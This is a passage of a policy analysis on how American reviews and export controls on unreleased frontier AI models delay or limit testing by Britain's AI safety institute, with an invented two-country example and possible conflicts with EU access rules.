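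Britain needs the same warning. After the institute tested Mythos and Fable, it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on their defences. Suppose a developer plans to launch a model 35 days after finishing it, and the American review takes 30 days. If the British review started only after the American one ended, Britain would have five days to test the model and prepare. If both reviews began on the first day, each country would have the full 35.

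An American review that comes first therefore does little harm if the launch also waits for British testing, but a lot if the model launches without it. To justify making the British wait, American officials would need to show that simultaneous testing is dangerous, perhaps because British testers might leak the model. They do not make that claim in their reported statements. Washington can make such a request because the developers are American, but that does not explain why the delay would make anyone safer.

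### Control over exports and opposition to foreign law

The June order and the September request were directed at American companies and concerned what they could share. Neither called for another country to change its AI law, and Britain has no law on frontier models for Washington to oppose. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the centre is not known to have been involved. These measures are therefore not evidence that the centre has used its clause on foreign regulation.

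They could still weaken a foreign law. In the invented example, Norland could make Sudmark's limit on attacker uplift useless, without ever mentioning the limit, by forbidding its developers to send Sudmark a model for testing. Sudmark's best response would be to ban the sale of any model it could not test, but its own companies would then lose access to the model.

This problem could become serious in the EU. If an American export order prohibited a developer from giving the Commission the access it can demand, the developer would have to break American or EU rules, or stop selling the model in Europe. A voluntary request like the one in September would give the developer a much weaker excuse for refusing access.

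### Cooperation by permission

Optimists can point out that technical cooperation has survived political disagreement. The United States has stayed in the network through a change of president, a new mandate for its centre and a quarrel over global AI rules. The American and British institutes published their joint study of Kimi K3 in July 2026, weeks after the export controls. The interruption in September was also short, since Narayan announced new tests 18 days after Politico's report.

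The pessimistic view is that cooperation lasts only while the country hosting the developers permits it. In June, the US government cut off foreign users of two models in a single evening. In September, it could apparently delay British tests with just a request, without a new law or formal order. Britain then regained access through a minister's lobbying rather than by right.

The optimists are right that institutes can cooperate on shared methods and on models that anyone can download. The joint study of Kimi K3 didn't require an American developer to share an unreleased model, because Kimi K3 is Chinese. The pessimists have the better case on unreleased American models, where early testing matters most because flaws are easiest to fix before release. Better relations between scientists will not remove the dependence on Washington, but a British institute that finds flaws the Americans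 missed gives Washington a reason to keep sharing.

A public record of testers' access would show which view fits the next few years. For each leading American model, it would list when American and foreign testers received access, when the model went on sale, and the reason for any refusal. The optimists would have a much stronger case if British testers got at least two weeks with nine of the next ten models, even while London and Washington were arguing over Burnham's proposed G20 compact. If access disappeared during political disputes and came back after concessions, that would be strong evidence that it depended on permission.

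Developers may also exclude foreign testers for commercial reasons. British officials told the Financial Times that the refusal over Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. A written agreement between the two governments could limit how long an American review delays British testing, but it would not oblige a company to take part.
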